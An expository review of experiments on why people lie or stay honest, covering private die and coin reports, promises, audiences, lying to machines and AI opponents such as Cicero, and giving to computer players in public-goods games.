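These results suggest that some people will give up a little money to tell the truth even when a lie would hurt nobody. They don't show how much people would give up. López-Pérez and Spiegelman ask whether honesty would collapse if it cost €5. They also ask whether people dislike lying or enjoy telling the truth, and propose letting the sender earn €15 by staying silent. Someone who only dislikes lying would then stay silent after seeing a blue circle and keep the extra euro.

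Students were instructed to choose as they preferred, with no mention of truth or lies, and an assistant who didn't know the details of the experiment paid them. These precautions make it less likely that students were honest to please the researchers. But the students knew the researchers would have their answers, so the experiment cannot distinguish a dislike of lying from a wish to look decent to a scientist.

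### Who pays for the lie

Kajackaite and Gneezy (2017), in *Incentives and cheating*, note that a private report task rules out concern for others as a motive only if the participant ignores the experimenter's payoff. Someone may be honest to avoid taking a researcher's money, or lie freely because a university can afford it.

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi tested this by making another participant bear the loss. In one version of the die task, a second student received whatever the first left of the five francs. If the first student rolled a two but claimed five francs, the second received nothing instead of three francs. The second student sent and received no messages and made no decisions.

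The 78 people who could take money from another student by lying claimed 3.18 francs on average, against 3.46 for the 80 people in the same sessions whose lies cost the experimenter. In the first group 26 percent claimed four francs, compared with 40 percent in the second, but the shares claiming the full five were nearly equal, at 26.9 and 27.5 percent. The overall difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi acknowledge that their samples were small.

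Abeler and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from nearly a dozen studies in which the money gained by lying came from another participant. People behaved very much as they did when it came from the experimenter. So the victim's identity seems to matter little in private reports, at least when the victim is a stranger and the amounts are small.

This is surprising given Gneezy's 2005 experiment, in which senders lied less than half as often when the lie cost the receiver $10 instead of $1. But Gneezy's receivers read the message and acted on it, whereas the second student in Zurich only found out what he had been paid. A speaker may feel more responsible for someone she has misled than for someone who just ends up with less. Gneezy also varied the size of the loss, while Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi varied who bore it.

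The number-reporting game of Gneezy and colleagues has a listener, but the sender's pay still depends only on her report. If the true number was one, she could gain 10 by reporting six, and senders did so 52 percent of the time. If it was five, reporting six gained her only 2, and senders did so 33 percent of the time. In both cases, a receiver who believed the lie lost 10.

People here lied more when they stood to gain more, although the size of the gain hardly mattered in the pooled private reports. Gneezy and colleagues could see every lie, and they warn that participants who cannot hide from the experimenter may follow social norms more closely. Their senders also played 24 rounds, and lying after a one or a two roughly doubled over that time. Any of these features could explain why the size of the gain mattered more, so the comparison with private reports does not show what effect the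 listener alone had.

### Revealing the sender to an observer

If people are honest partly because they fear looking like liars, revealing their identity to an observer should make them more honest. Van de Ven and Villeval (2015), in *Dishonesty under scrutiny*, tested this in Lyon by adding a third player to Gneezy's sender-receiver game. The receiver chose between two options, one paying the sender €15 and the receiver €4, the other paying the sender €5 and the receiver €15. The observer saw the message, knew all the payoffs, and earned €7 if the receiver chose the sender's preferred option and €6 otherwise.

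In the basic version, the observer didn't know which person in the room had sent the message. In another version, each sender had to stand up before choosing, so that her observer could identify her. The rates of lying were similar, at 45 percent of the 31 anonymous senders and 47 percent of the 36 who stood up.

This is weaker evidence against social image concern than it looks. Someone observed the message in both versions, so the experiment compares a known sender with an anonymous one and has no condition without an observer. The observer also gained €1 if the lie worked and may have approved of it. In a further version, van de Ven and Villeval let senders and observers chat for three minutes beforehand. Many pairs discussed whether the receiver would believe the message, but almost none asked whether lying was wrong.

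In a second experiment, van de Ven and Villeval discouraged senders from deceiving with the truth by offering ten options, only one of which paid the sender well. All the senders had to stand up, so the observer could see who they were. When the observer again gained from the lie, 84 percent of 32 senders lied, and 83 percent of 29 senders still lied when it cost the observer €8.

Van de Ven and Villeval calculated that their first experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 30 percentage points or more, so it could have missed a moderate effect of being identified. They also suggest that senders thought the lie was justified, because an honest sender who was believed got €5 while the receiver got €15. If so, senders would have had little reason to hide the lie.

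### Promises without their original hearer

A person may also make a promise and then deal with somebody who never heard it, or the message may never arrive. In Charness and Dufwenberg's trust game, player A always reads B's promise and remains B's partner, so B may keep it out of guilt or because she has given her word.

Vanberg's 2008 experiment separated the two motives by switching partners. After players exchanged messages, some of those who had to decide were moved to a new partner, who might have received a promise from someone else. The deciding player knew about the switch, but the new partner didn't. A new partner who had received a promise therefore had the same hopes as if the deciding player had made it, though the deciding player had promised him nothing.

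In Vanberg's experiment, players kept their own promises more often than they honoured promises that others had made to their new partners. Guilt aversion alone doesn't predict this difference, since a player would disappoint either partner equally. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi read the result as evidence that people dislike lying itself.

In his game, Vanberg replaced the hearer only after the promise had arrived, so his result does not show whether people keep a promise that nobody received. We can still use the formula for weighing gains against losses to work out how people would act under each motive. Suppose a man expects €8 if he has received a promise and €5 if he hasn't, and he gets nothing if the other player keeps the money.

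Suppose two players, Anna and Ben, might keep the money. Anna minds disappointing people, and her guilt weight is €0.50 per euro, but breaking her word costs her only €0.80. Ben's guilt weight is €0.10 per euro, but breaking his word costs him €2. Neither cares about image. The table shows what keeping the money would cost each of them.

| What the man was promised | Cost to Anna | Cost to Ben |
|---|---|---|
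| The player promised him the money, and he knows it | €4.80 | €2.80 |
| Someone else promised him the money, and he knows it | €4.00 | €0.80 |
| The player promised him the money, but the message was lost | €3.30 | €2.50 |
| Nobody promised him anything | €2.50 | €0.50 |

If breaking a promise gained her €3.60, Anna would still honour one made by a stranger, but she would break her own if she knew it had been lost. For €2, Ben would break a stranger's promise but keep his own, even if he knew it had been lost. Vanberg's players behaved more like Ben. If they were also like him in other respects, we would expect most of them to keep a promise that never arrived.

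But someone may feel bound by a promise only once another person has accepted it. She would then be like Ben toward a partner who had read her message, but feel free to break the promise if the message was lost. Partner switching cannot detect this, because the original partner had always received the promise. To test it, an experimenter would have to lose some promises at random, tell the players whose promises were lost, and compare how often players kept lost and delivered promises.

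The comparison should include only players who had made a promise. Those who promise may be more trustworthy to begin with, so comparing them with players who stayed silent doesn't measure the effect of the promise itself.

### The experimenter as an audience

The researcher who reads a private report may well think that a claim of five francs is more likely to be a lie than a claim of two. The chip experiment suggests that participants care about this kind of suspicion.

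Partial lying fits the same explanation. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi asked 41 people who were new to the die task to guess what others had reported. On average, they expected 17 percent to claim four francs, which is about the honest rate, and 28 percent to claim five. A liar who stopped at four could therefore hope to avoid suspicion. 27 percent of first-timers actually claimed four francs, and many of those claims were false.

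Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg (2016) built a model on this idea in *Lies in Disguise*, which has the same main title as the paper on the Zurich experiment. As Abeler and colleagues describe it, people in the model care about how much an audience thinks they have cheated. Such a model does not require another player, because the experimenter can be the audience. Abeler and colleagues also describe a model by Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel (2018) that combines a wish to seem honest with a cost of lying that depends on the money gained.

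Abeler and colleagues compared private draws with computer draws to test directly whether it matters what the researchers can find out. A double-blind procedure reassured participants that lying would have no later consequences, such as exclusion from future experiments. People over-reported significantly less when the true number was on the computer, and none of them reported a lower number than they had drawn.

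A dislike of lying alone does not predict this difference, because the lie is the same whether or not the researchers can recover the truth. A wish to look honest does not explain everything either. Abeler and colleagues show that if people cared only about looking honest, they would often all make the same report, which does not happen in the pooled studies. So the only two models that fit their results include both motives.

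Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi tried to keep the experimenter from learning what each participant had claimed. They gave each participant an envelope containing five one-franc coins and an empty envelope. The participant rolled the die, kept the coins she claimed to have won and sealed the rest in the spare envelope. In one version, 140 people left the sealed envelope on their desks, where the experimenter could match it to them. In the other, 137 people dropped it into a box by the door, so nobody could find out how much each person had taken.

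When the envelopes went into the box, 33 percent of people took all five coins, compared with 29 percent when the envelopes stayed on the desks. With samples of this size, the study could easily have missed a real difference of ten points. Still, if fear of the experimenter's opinion were the main reason for honesty, we would expect many more people to empty the envelope once it was anonymous.

Nine of the 137 people who used the box took no coins. By the same reasoning as before, this implies that about 39 percent would have been honest whatever they rolled, though an estimate based on nine people is very uncertain. These nine gave up as much as five francs when no player had heard a report from them and the experimenter could not trace the envelope. Of all the results in these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that people can be honest when nobody hears them.

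Even so, the participants knew that someone would open the box, count the coins and draw conclusions about the group. The money they left behind also went back to the experimenter, so a participant who felt sorry for the researchers had a reason to leave some.

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi think participants may have cared how they looked to themselves. A participant who wants to think of herself as honest and not greedy can take four coins instead of five and feel better about it. Anonymity doesn't stop her from judging herself, because she knows what she rolled.

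## Human lying to machines

Participants in private report tasks seem to be honest partly because they care what the experimenter might think. If so, they should cheat more when they report to a machine instead of a person, even if the money and the secrecy stay the same. *Honesty in the Digital Age* (Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche, 2018) tested this in two experiments with 848 participants and found about three times as much cheating toward a machine as toward a person.

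### Coin tosses reported to a person or a machine

The 468 people in the first experiment came from a participant pool at two Zurich universities and took part over Skype, usually from home. An experimenter asked them to get a coin, a pen and some paper. They tossed the coin ten times in private and wrote down the results. For each toss, a table showed whether heads or tails would win 2 Swiss francs, so participants could earn up to 20 francs (about $20) depending on what they reported.

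Participants then reported each toss as heads or tails through one of four channels. Some made a voice call to the experimenter, and others typed their results to the experimenter in a chat. The rest used a machine, either a plain online form or an automated phone line that played prompts in the experimenters' recorded voices. Participants knew which channel they would use before they tossed the coin, and the experimenters promised in the instructions that nobody would ask questions about the results.

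One theory of communication predicts that people will lie more to a person than to a machine, because a richer channel such as a phone call makes it easier to lie convincingly. In a diary study by Hancock and colleagues that Maréchal and colleagues cite, people said they were twice as likely to lie face to face as by email. But participants in the coin experiment didn't need to persuade anyone, because the experimenter paid them whatever they claimed.

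The researchers ran the experiment in two waves, in 2013 and a year later.

| Channel | Wave | People | Tosses reported as wins | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to the experimenter | 1 | 85 | 53.5% | 7.0% |
| Chat with the experimenter | 1 | 86 | 55.9% | 11.8% |
| Online form | 1 | 86 | 62.0% | 24.0% |
| Call to the experimenter | 2 | 67 | 54.0% | 8.0% |
| Automated phone line | 2 | 69 | 60.1% | 20.2% |
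| Online form | 2 | 75 | 61.3% | 22.6% |

The cheating rate is the share of losing tosses that people reported as wins. If nobody reported a win as a loss, it is twice the share of all tosses reported as wins, minus one.

Across both waves, the cheating rate was 7.6 percent for calls and 23.4 percent for the online form, which is the source of the "three times" figure. The ratio is less certain because so few people cheated on the phone. The first-wave calls are consistent with any rate from zero to about 14 percent. But the difference between the call and the form was almost the same in both waves, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The extra earnings were also small. An honest participant would earn 10 francs on average, while callers earned about 10.70 and users of the form about 12.30. Most people who reported to a machine therefore still gave up most of what they could have gained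 by lying.

People who typed to the experimenter in the chat cheated significantly less than people who typed into the form, and not significantly more than callers, so typing instead of speaking was not the main cause of the extra cheating on the form. Participants who heard the experimenter's recorded voice on the automated line cheated significantly more than those who spoke to the experimenter, and about as much as those who used the form. A human voice was therefore not enough to keep people honest.

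Two earlier studies, one by Abeler, Becker and Falk and one by Conrads and Lotz, found no significant difference between reporting by telephone and by computer. Maréchal and colleagues object that these studies changed both the presence of a person and the use of voice or text. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't explain why the results differ, because Maréchal and colleagues' own comparison between the call and the form also changed both and found a large gap.

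### From cheating to social image

Maréchal and colleagues think people cheat less toward a person than toward a machine because they want to look honest. If so, a person's presence should mainly discourage suspicious-looking claims, such as winning eight or more tosses out of ten. An honest participant has only a 5.5 percent chance of winning that many, but about a 32 percent chance of winning six or seven.

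The results fit this prediction. Of the 238 people who reported to a person, 8.4 percent claimed eight or more wins, compared with 20.9 percent of the 230 who reported to a machine. In both groups, roughly 41 percent claimed six or seven wins, more than honest reporting would produce. So people seem to have told small lies to both kinds of counterpart, but large ones mostly to machines.

However, a participant who claims nine wins has usually told more lies than one who claims six, because each toss is a separate statement. If people feel they owe a machine less honesty and so mind each lie less, they would tell more lies, and claims of eight, nine and ten would become more common even if nobody cared about looking suspicious. The similar number of sixes and sevens doesn't rule this out, because some people may have moved up from five to six while others moved from seven to nine.

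For more direct evidence, Maréchal and colleagues described the experiment to 156 people online and asked them to imagine reporting by phone to the experimenter and to the automated line. Respondents expected to feel another person's presence much less with the automated line (by 1.6 standard deviations) and to care much less about what the experimenter thought of them (by 1.5). In a statistical decomposition, the weaker sense of presence accounted for about 88 percent of the drop in concern about the experimenter's opinion.

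The respondents also predicted how many wins participants had claimed, guessing 5.9 for the call and 7.3 for the automated line. The true averages were 5.4 and 6.0, so the respondents got the direction right but more than doubled the difference. They were imagining the situation and comparing both versions, which made it easy to see what the researchers were interested in. Their answers show that the social image explanation seems natural to people, but are weak evidence about what the original participants felt.

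Even participants who reported to a machine had a potential human audience. The experimenters knew every participant's name and email address, and a human experimenter was involved in the payments whatever the channel. An experimenter can be just as suspicious of nine wins reported on a form as of nine wins reported by phone. Social image can therefore explain the result only if being suspected by someone who is listening hurts more than being suspected by someone who will read the report later. Maréchal and colleagues accordingly describe what they changed as "human presence". If they are right, people worry less about how a lie makes them look when they tell it to a machine, even when they know that a person may read the record.

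They also checked several other explanations. One was that some participants feared being caught, especially by a person, even though nobody could prove that they had cheated. If so, cautious people should have cheated less overall, and a person's presence should have affected them more. Neither pattern was statistically significant, but the estimates were in the predicted direction, and the test was not precise enough to rule out a moderate effect.

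Time pressure is a less likely explanation, since participants reported almost identical, low levels of it with people and machines. Whether the participant and the experimenter shared a gender or native language also made no difference. Maréchal and colleagues admit that callers may have worried about a cough or some other sign of doubt from the experimenter. They argue that this worry would still fit their explanation, because only someone who cares about her image would mind such a sign.

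### Choosing the machine

In the second experiment, participants chose the channel themselves. The 380 new participants first tossed a coin ten times and reported the results on the online form, claiming 58.4 percent wins. They then tossed ten more times, wrote down the results and decided whether to report them by form or by calling the experimenter. To save effort, the researchers invited only a random one in four to complete this second part.

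Of the participants, 49.5 percent chose the form, and those who had claimed more wins in the first part were more likely to choose it. In one estimate, each additional claimed win raised the probability by about 4 percentage points. In another, each claimed win above five raised it by about 6 points.

The true link between cheating and avoiding people may be stronger than measured, because the number of wins someone claimed doesn't reliably show whether they cheated. Some people who claimed eight wins were lucky, and some who claimed five had won only three. Many honest people also prefer forms for ordinary reasons, so a company that treated everyone who avoids the phone as a suspect would mostly bother innocent customers. Maréchal and colleagues suggest, however, that firms could use the choice to decide whom to audit.

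They also considered whether cheats might simply be more introverted. They estimated that, to explain the result, such a hidden trait would have to be about 35 times as strongly related to the choice as the traits they had measured, such as age and field of study, and work in the opposite direction. This estimate depends on the assumption that measured traits are a guide to unmeasured ones, and age and field of study don't tell us much about personality.

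Of the 88 people who completed the second part, those who called the experimenter claimed 59.7 percent wins and those who used the form claimed 65.9 percent. Some people cheated even when they called a person, and the callers cheated more than those in the first experiment, which is odd because the most dishonest people had more often chosen the form. Maréchal and colleagues suggest that honest people, who expected to earn less, may have been more likely to drop out, or that practice made people cheat more, as it did in the Zurich die experiment.

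### Lies to an AI opponent

Lying in the board game Diplomacy is part of a long conversation, unlike a coin-toss report, which is a single statement with no reply. Seven players control European powers before the First World War, negotiate alliances and then submit their moves, often breaking their word. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu et al., 2024) reports 24 games in which two to four people played and Cicero, an AI system from Meta that negotiates in ordinary English, filled the remaining places.

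The players labelled each message they sent as true, false or neutral. They marked about 5.3 percent of their 5,151 messages to Cicero as deliberate lies, compared with 2.0 percent of their 2,276 messages to other people, so the rate was about 2.7 times as high for Cicero. These rates use message counts that Wongkamjan and colleagues give elsewhere. As shares of all 7,395 messages, lies to Cicero (273, or 3.7 percent) were six times as common as lies to people (45, or 0.6 percent), but that comparison doesn't account for players sending far more messages to Cicero.

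The players knew that a computer was taking part but not which powers it controlled, and during the game they guessed which opponents were human. Wongkamjan and colleagues scored these guesses from 0 to 1 with a measure that penalizes both missed bots and people mistaken for bots. The average score was 0.58 by the end of the first movement turn and 0.81 at the end of the game. Players therefore told some lies to Cicero thinking it was a person and some to people they thought were bots. If players lie more when they think they are addressing a bot, these mistakes would make the measured difference in lying smaller than the real one.

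But the players also had other reasons to lie to Cicero. It won 20 of the 24 games, so it was often the opponent they had most reason to mislead. They also suspected it of lying more, marking 14.4 percent of its messages as lies compared with 7.1 percent of messages from people. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that players lied to Cicero strategically because they believed it didn't hold grudges. On that view, players minded lying to Cicero as much as lying to people, but expected less retaliation later in the game.

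People labelled more of their messages to the bot Cicero as lies than of their messages to other people. Wongkamjan and colleagues also used software to extract the moves that players promised in their messages and compared them with the moves they made. But by this measure, people broke promises in 1.2 percent of their messages to Cicero and 1.5 percent of their messages to other people.

Only about half of the broken promises the software flagged were real, and it missed lies about anything other than specific moves. The labels may also be biased, since a player may find it easier to admit to the researchers that she lied to a bot than that she lied to a person. At most 69 people told all 318 lies, so a few frequent liars could have had a large influence on the results.

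How a bot behaves can also affect people's willingness to deceive. *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation* (Mell, Lucas and colleagues, 2020) studied people who bargained with bots that never used deceptive tactics. As The Psychologist describes one of the experiments, people who faced a tough, competitive bot became more willing to use deceptive tactics in future, while those who faced a fair one became less willing. Whether the bot was nice or nasty made no difference. Every participant faced a bot, so the experiment doesn't show whether a tough person would have had the same effect. It also measured only what people said they would do.

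### Claims, purchases and taxes

Companies and tax authorities use machines to collect statements that people have a financial reason to falsify. In *Would I lie to you?*, Biener and Waeber (2024) studied how interacting with chatbots affects honesty. According to a summary in *Human vs. algorithmic auditors* (2025), participants reported random draws that nobody else had seen and were more honest with a person than with a chatbot. The difference seemed to depend on how much agency people saw in the counterpart, and on social image and norms. The role of norms supports the suspicion that people feel they owe a machine less honesty.

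The same summary describes a tax experiment by LaMothe and Bobek (2020), in which people were more willing to misreport to tax software than to a human professional. LaMothe and Bobek attribute this to a weaker sense that someone was present, much as Maréchal and colleagues do. But outside the laboratory, a professional might also question an implausible figure, so a taxpayer who prefers to lie to software may be avoiding questions as well as embarrassment. The false figure costs the tax authority the same in both cases, so concern for the victim doesn't explain the preference.

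Consumer research has put more emphasis on guilt. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *AI increases unethical consumer behavior due to reduced anticipatory guilt*, argue that customers behave worse toward AI agents and robots because they expect to feel less guilty about it. This explanation doesn't fit easily with guilt as economists define it. A false refund claim takes the same amount from a shop whether an employee or a robot handles it, so a customer who minds only the shop's loss should feel equally guilty in both cases. She might also feel guilty toward the employee for deceiving him or getting him into trouble. Or what she calls guilt may be closer to embarrassment, in which case the explanation would again be social image.

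The machine's role also seems to matter. *Unethical Consumer Behavior Following Artificial Intelligence Agent Encounters* reports a field study and four experiments based on imagined scenarios. Consumers were more likely to behave unethically toward an AI agent presented as a servant than toward one presented as a partner, because they more readily excused themselves in advance. Both agents were machines, so the absence of a human judge can't explain this difference. But unethical consumer behaviour covers more than lying, and participants in the experiments may have misjudged what they would really do.

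### Machines that watch or check

Some machines make people more honest than they are when alone. *Human vs. algorithmic auditors* cites experiments by Petisca and colleagues (2022) with a robot and by Mol and colleagues (2020) with a digital avatar. In both, people cheated less when the machine signalled awareness of the situation than when nobody was there, even though it couldn't intervene. Maréchal and colleagues also cite a 2015 study by Hoffman and colleagues, in which a monitoring robot reduced cheating about as much as a human observer did.

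These results are compatible with the heavy cheating toward the automated phone line, which played the same prompts whatever participants said and so gave them no sign that it was tracking their answers. A machine that appears to follow what a person is doing may make her feel observed, which would be a kind of image concern, or make her wonder whether it is recording her, which would be a fear of detection. Comparing how people behave with such a machine and how they behave alone can't separate these two explanations.

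*Human vs. algorithmic auditors* directly compares human and machine auditors when lies can be caught and punished. In the experiment, 170 students in Paderborn drew a card with a number from 1 to 6, then typed a number into a computer. One student per session won €15 times the number they reported, unless an auditor reduced the prize. The researchers had secretly made 95 of the 100 cards twos, so they could tell that almost anyone who reported a higher number had lied.

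The audit had two steps. The chance of a check rose with the number reported, from 10 percent for a one to 60 percent for a six. If the check revealed a lie, the chance of a penalty rose with the size of the lie. A student who drew a two and reported a six had a 60 percent chance of being checked and, if checked, a two-thirds chance of being penalized, or 40 percent overall. If she won the prize draw, she had a 60 percent chance of getting €90 and a 40 percent chance of getting €15, an average of €60. Honesty would earn her €30, so lying paid more on average but was riskier.

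The experimenter audited some students by drawing numbered balls, and a computer program audited others. Half the groups knew the rules, while the rest knew only that a person or a machine would decide whether to check them and whether to reduce the prize. The actual odds were the same for everyone.

| Auditor | Rules | Students | Reported too high a number | Average report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
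| Person | Known | 48 | 47.9% | 3.06 |
| Machine | Known | 41 | 48.8% | 3.17 |
| Person | Hidden | 43 | 39.5% | 3.21 |
| Machine | Hidden | 38 | 57.9% | 4.16 |

When students knew the rules, they behaved almost the same way with the two auditors. When the rules were hidden, liars exaggerated by an average of 0.7 points more if the auditor was a machine. Eighteen of the 38 students in that group reported a six, and hardly anyone told a smaller lie. The researchers suggest that students who can't estimate the risk have little reason to stop at a moderate lie, since any lie might be caught.

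This evidence is weaker than the sample of 170 suggests. The comparison of how much people exaggerated when the rules were hidden includes only those who lied, 17 with a human auditor and 22 with a machine, and its p-value was 0.044, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The share of students who lied did not differ significantly among the four groups.

The results with known rules also don't contradict Maréchal and colleagues. All the students typed their reports into a computer, so nobody was listening when they lied. Each session had about 17 students, and a human auditor would confront only the one winner and might never learn of the lie. Most students therefore had little reason to worry about the auditor's opinion.

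### What the meta-analysis adds

*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 162 studies of how people respond to human and artificial partners that perform equally well. Its meta-analysis combines 146 of these studies and gives separate estimates for 23 types of response. The artificial partners include chatbots, robots and virtual humans, and in some studies a person secretly controlled the machine.

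The table lists the results most relevant to honesty. Hedges' g is the difference between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, and a negative value means people showed less of the response toward the machine. I² is the estimated share of the variation in results that comes from real differences between studies rather than chance.

| Response | Hedges' g | 95% interval | Studies | I² |
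|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral engagement | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 | 8 | 0% |
| Prosocial behaviour | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 | 9 | 22% |
| Sense of the partner's presence | −0.28 | −0.52 to −0.05 | 9 | 68% |
| Agency seen in the partner | −0.71 | −1.16 to −0.25 | 11 | 95% |
| Trusting behaviour | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 | 18 | 61% |
| Disclosing personal information | 0.03 | −0.16 to 0.21 | 9 | 45% |

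Moral engagement is the closest category to honesty, but it combines moral acts, intentions and feelings of guilt. A difference of 0.38 means about 65 percent of people with a human partner score above the average person with a machine, so the two groups overlap heavily. The coin-toss differences are similar in size. Based on a rough calculation from the intervals Maréchal and colleagues report, the gap is about 0.36 standard deviations between the live call and the automated line, and about 0.49 between the call and the form in the first wave.

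Prosocial behaviour, such as sharing money in a dictator game, differed more between human and machine partners. But people were about as willing to trust machines and tell them personal things as they were with other people, so they do not take machines less seriously in every respect.

Eight studies are too few to establish that the effect on moral engagement is the same everywhere, even with an I² of zero. Because the results varied so little, Zhou and colleagues did not test what makes this effect larger or smaller. They tested for publication bias only in categories with at least ten studies, which leaves out moral engagement and prosocial behaviour. If journals preferred studies that found a difference, the true effects could be smaller than reported.

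The estimate for presence makes the social image explanation look weaker. People in the survey by Maréchal and colleagues expected presence to drop by 1.6 standard deviations, but the average drop across the nine studies was only 0.28, and Zhou and colleagues warn that even this figure is fragile. The machines in those studies were often more lifelike than a recorded prompt, which may explain part of the gap. If so, people should also lie less to a machine that seems more present, but none of these studies has both varied presence by degrees and measured lying.

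### No judge, no victim or less risk

People might lie more to a machine because nobody is there to judge them, because the lie has no victim, or because they think they are less likely to be caught. These explanations lead to different predictions, but most experiments change more than one of these factors at a time.

| Study | Could a person judge the speaker? | Who lost by the lie? | Risk of being caught | Result |
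|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maréchal and colleagues | A person was listening or reading along only in the call and chat | The experimenter, in every channel | None in any channel | More cheating toward machines |
| *Human vs. algorithmic auditors*, known rules | Only if a human auditor caught the winner | The experimenter | Same odds, and students knew them | No clear difference |
| *Human vs. algorithmic auditors*, hidden rules | Only if a human auditor caught the winner | The experimenter | Same odds, but students had to guess them | Larger lies with a machine auditor |
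| Wongkamjan and colleagues | Human opponents could | A human opponent or a bot | An opponent might notice and retaliate | More admitted lies to the bot, but no more broken commitments |

Maréchal and colleagues provide the best test of why people cheat more toward machines. The experimenter paid in every channel, so the lack of a victim can't explain the difference. Nobody could be caught either, although some participants may have feared they could be. The remaining explanations are that no one is judging them, or that custom makes lying to machines more acceptable.

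The experiment with auditors better isolates the risk of being caught, because students who knew the rules faced the same stated odds from both auditors. The difference appeared only when students had to guess. The researchers' explanation is that uncertainty leads to all-or-nothing choices. This doesn't require students to have thought the machine was easier to fool, though they may have. Asking them to estimate their chances of being caught would help show whether they did.

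None of these studies isolates the effect of having no victim. A study that did would let people lie to the same machine, with another participant bearing the loss in one version and nobody bearing it in the other. In the Zurich die experiment, it made little difference whether a student or the experimenter lost the money, which suggests that the victim would not matter much here either, at least for small sums.

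People may cheat less on the phone than on an online form because they fear looking dishonest to another person, or because they feel that lying to a form is more acceptable. An experimenter could test these explanations by combining the phone call and the online form with the chips that Abeler and colleagues used. Claiming the high number looks suspicious when few chips carry it. If people fear looking dishonest, the gap in cheating between the phone and the form should be wider when high numbers are rare than when they are common. If they just feel that lying to a form is more acceptable, the gap should be about the same in both cases.

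## What experiments learn by replacing a human player with a computer

None of the studies of lying to machines kept the machine the same and varied who lost because of the lie. Experiments on giving and cooperation have come closer, because economists have long used computers in place of human players. They keep the rules and the participant's own payoffs the same, replace the other player with a program, and compare how people behave. If people give $5 to a person and $2 to a program, the experimenter attributes the $3 difference to concern for people and the remaining $2 to something else, usually a misunderstanding of the game.

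The subtraction works only if replacing the player changes nothing else. But a participant who faces a program may also think differently about who collects the other player's earnings and how that player will respond to her, and she may not believe that it is a program.

### Giving to computers as a sign of confusion

*Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments* (Houser and Kurzban, 2002) used this method to study why people contribute to a common pool. Each of four players received 50 tokens in each of ten rounds. A player earned one cent for each token she kept. Each token she put into the pool paid half a cent to every player, including her, so contributing it cost her half a cent and produced two cents for the group. Each player earned a dollar a round if everyone contributed everything, and 50 cents if nobody contributed. But a player who kept all her tokens while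 the other three contributed everything would earn $1.25.

Twenty students at the University of Arizona played in groups of four, and another 32 each played with three computers. The computers' total contribution in each round was three-quarters of what the average human group had contributed in that round. Before every decision, the researchers told the student this total and reminded her that she couldn't affect it. Any token she contributed lost her half a cent and helped no other player. Houser and Kurzban therefore attributed all contributions in this version to confusion about how to earn money.

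| Share of tokens contributed | First round | Last round | All ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| With people | 62% | 51% | 52.8% |
| With computers | 46% | 14% | 28.6% |
| Difference (percentage points) | 16 | 37 | 24.2 |

They estimated that 54 percent of contributions in human groups came from confusion (28.6 divided by 52.8). Because contributions fell more with computers than with people, they also concluded that the whole decline in human groups came from students gradually working out the game.

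If the difference between the versions measures concern for other people, the table implies that this concern more than doubled over ten rounds. It is more likely that students learned faster with computers, because they knew the computers' contributions before deciding. Houser and Kurzban acknowledge that the incentives may have been clearer with computers, in which case their estimate of confusion in the human groups is too low.

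Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2008), in a comment also titled *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, kept participants confused by withholding the information they needed to understand the game. Learning in this state explained 41 percent of the decline in contributions in the standard game, which the researchers treat as a lower bound. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) also studied the decline, by separating what participants learned about others' contributions from what they learned about their own earnings. Their conclusion is the paper's title, *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*.

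### Matching a computer's contribution

Many people contribute more to a common pool when others do. Researchers call them conditional cooperators and usually assume that they care about fairness. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, tested this assumption by having people play with computers, whose welfare nobody can reasonably care about. The participants divided into the same types as people do with human partners, with some matching the computers' contributions and others giving nothing. Those who misunderstood how to maximize their income cooperated more, and the usual control questions did not guarantee that participants understood the game.

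Two studies of this kind had only 40 and 72 participants, and each compared its results with those from different people in earlier experiments. *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022) reports a larger version in Lausanne, in which the same 845 people played with both human and computer partners. Each participant had 20 units and stated how many she would contribute to a shared pool for each possible average contribution by her three partners, from 0 to 20. Every unit in the pool paid 0.4 units to each player, so someone who contributed all 20 got back only 8 from her own contribution. The computers contributed random amounts, and participants had to click a button to confirm they understood that they were grouped only with the computer.

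| Behaviour | With people | With computers |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution | 34% | 30% |
| Participants who gave more when partners gave more | 76% | 69% |
| Participants who never gave anything | 10% | 17% |

If conditional cooperators care about fairness to people, they should match human partners' contributions and give computers nothing. Only 7 percent of participants did this, while 65 percent conditionally cooperated with both humans and computers.

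Average contributions to computers were 89 percent as large as contributions to people in Lausanne, compared with 54 percent in Arizona. One reason may be that the Lausanne participants filled in 21 boxes, one for each possible average, and a puzzled participant might infer that her answers ought to differ. They also couldn't learn from their earnings over a series of rounds. The researchers filled in zeros in advance for 64 participants, and 45 of them still changed some of the zeros to give money to the computers, so laziness can't explain the result.

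Wang and colleagues argued in 2024 that confusion does not explain cooperation in these games. They required participants to answer a quiz correctly before playing, and afterwards only 2.5 percent in one study and 4 percent in another seemed to misunderstand the game. But Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* that 74 percent of participants in the second study then failed a question from the 2016 experiment, which asked whether the most profitable contribution depends on what others contribute. It does not. A participant may know what to do when others' contributions are fixed and still think that her own contribution will prompt them to give more.

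Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, note that Wang and colleagues also found substantial giving to computers. They cite an earlier finding that people gave computers less when the instructions called contributions "donations" instead of "investments". The amount of confusion measured with computer players therefore depends partly on the wording of the instructions.

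### Habit and strategy

Someone who understands the game might still cooperate with a computer out of habit. The Lausanne researchers mention a study in which people who said they had acted as if the computers were human also gave them more. They point out that confusion could explain this equally well, because a person who wrongly thinks she earns more by matching what her partners give will match humans and computers alike.

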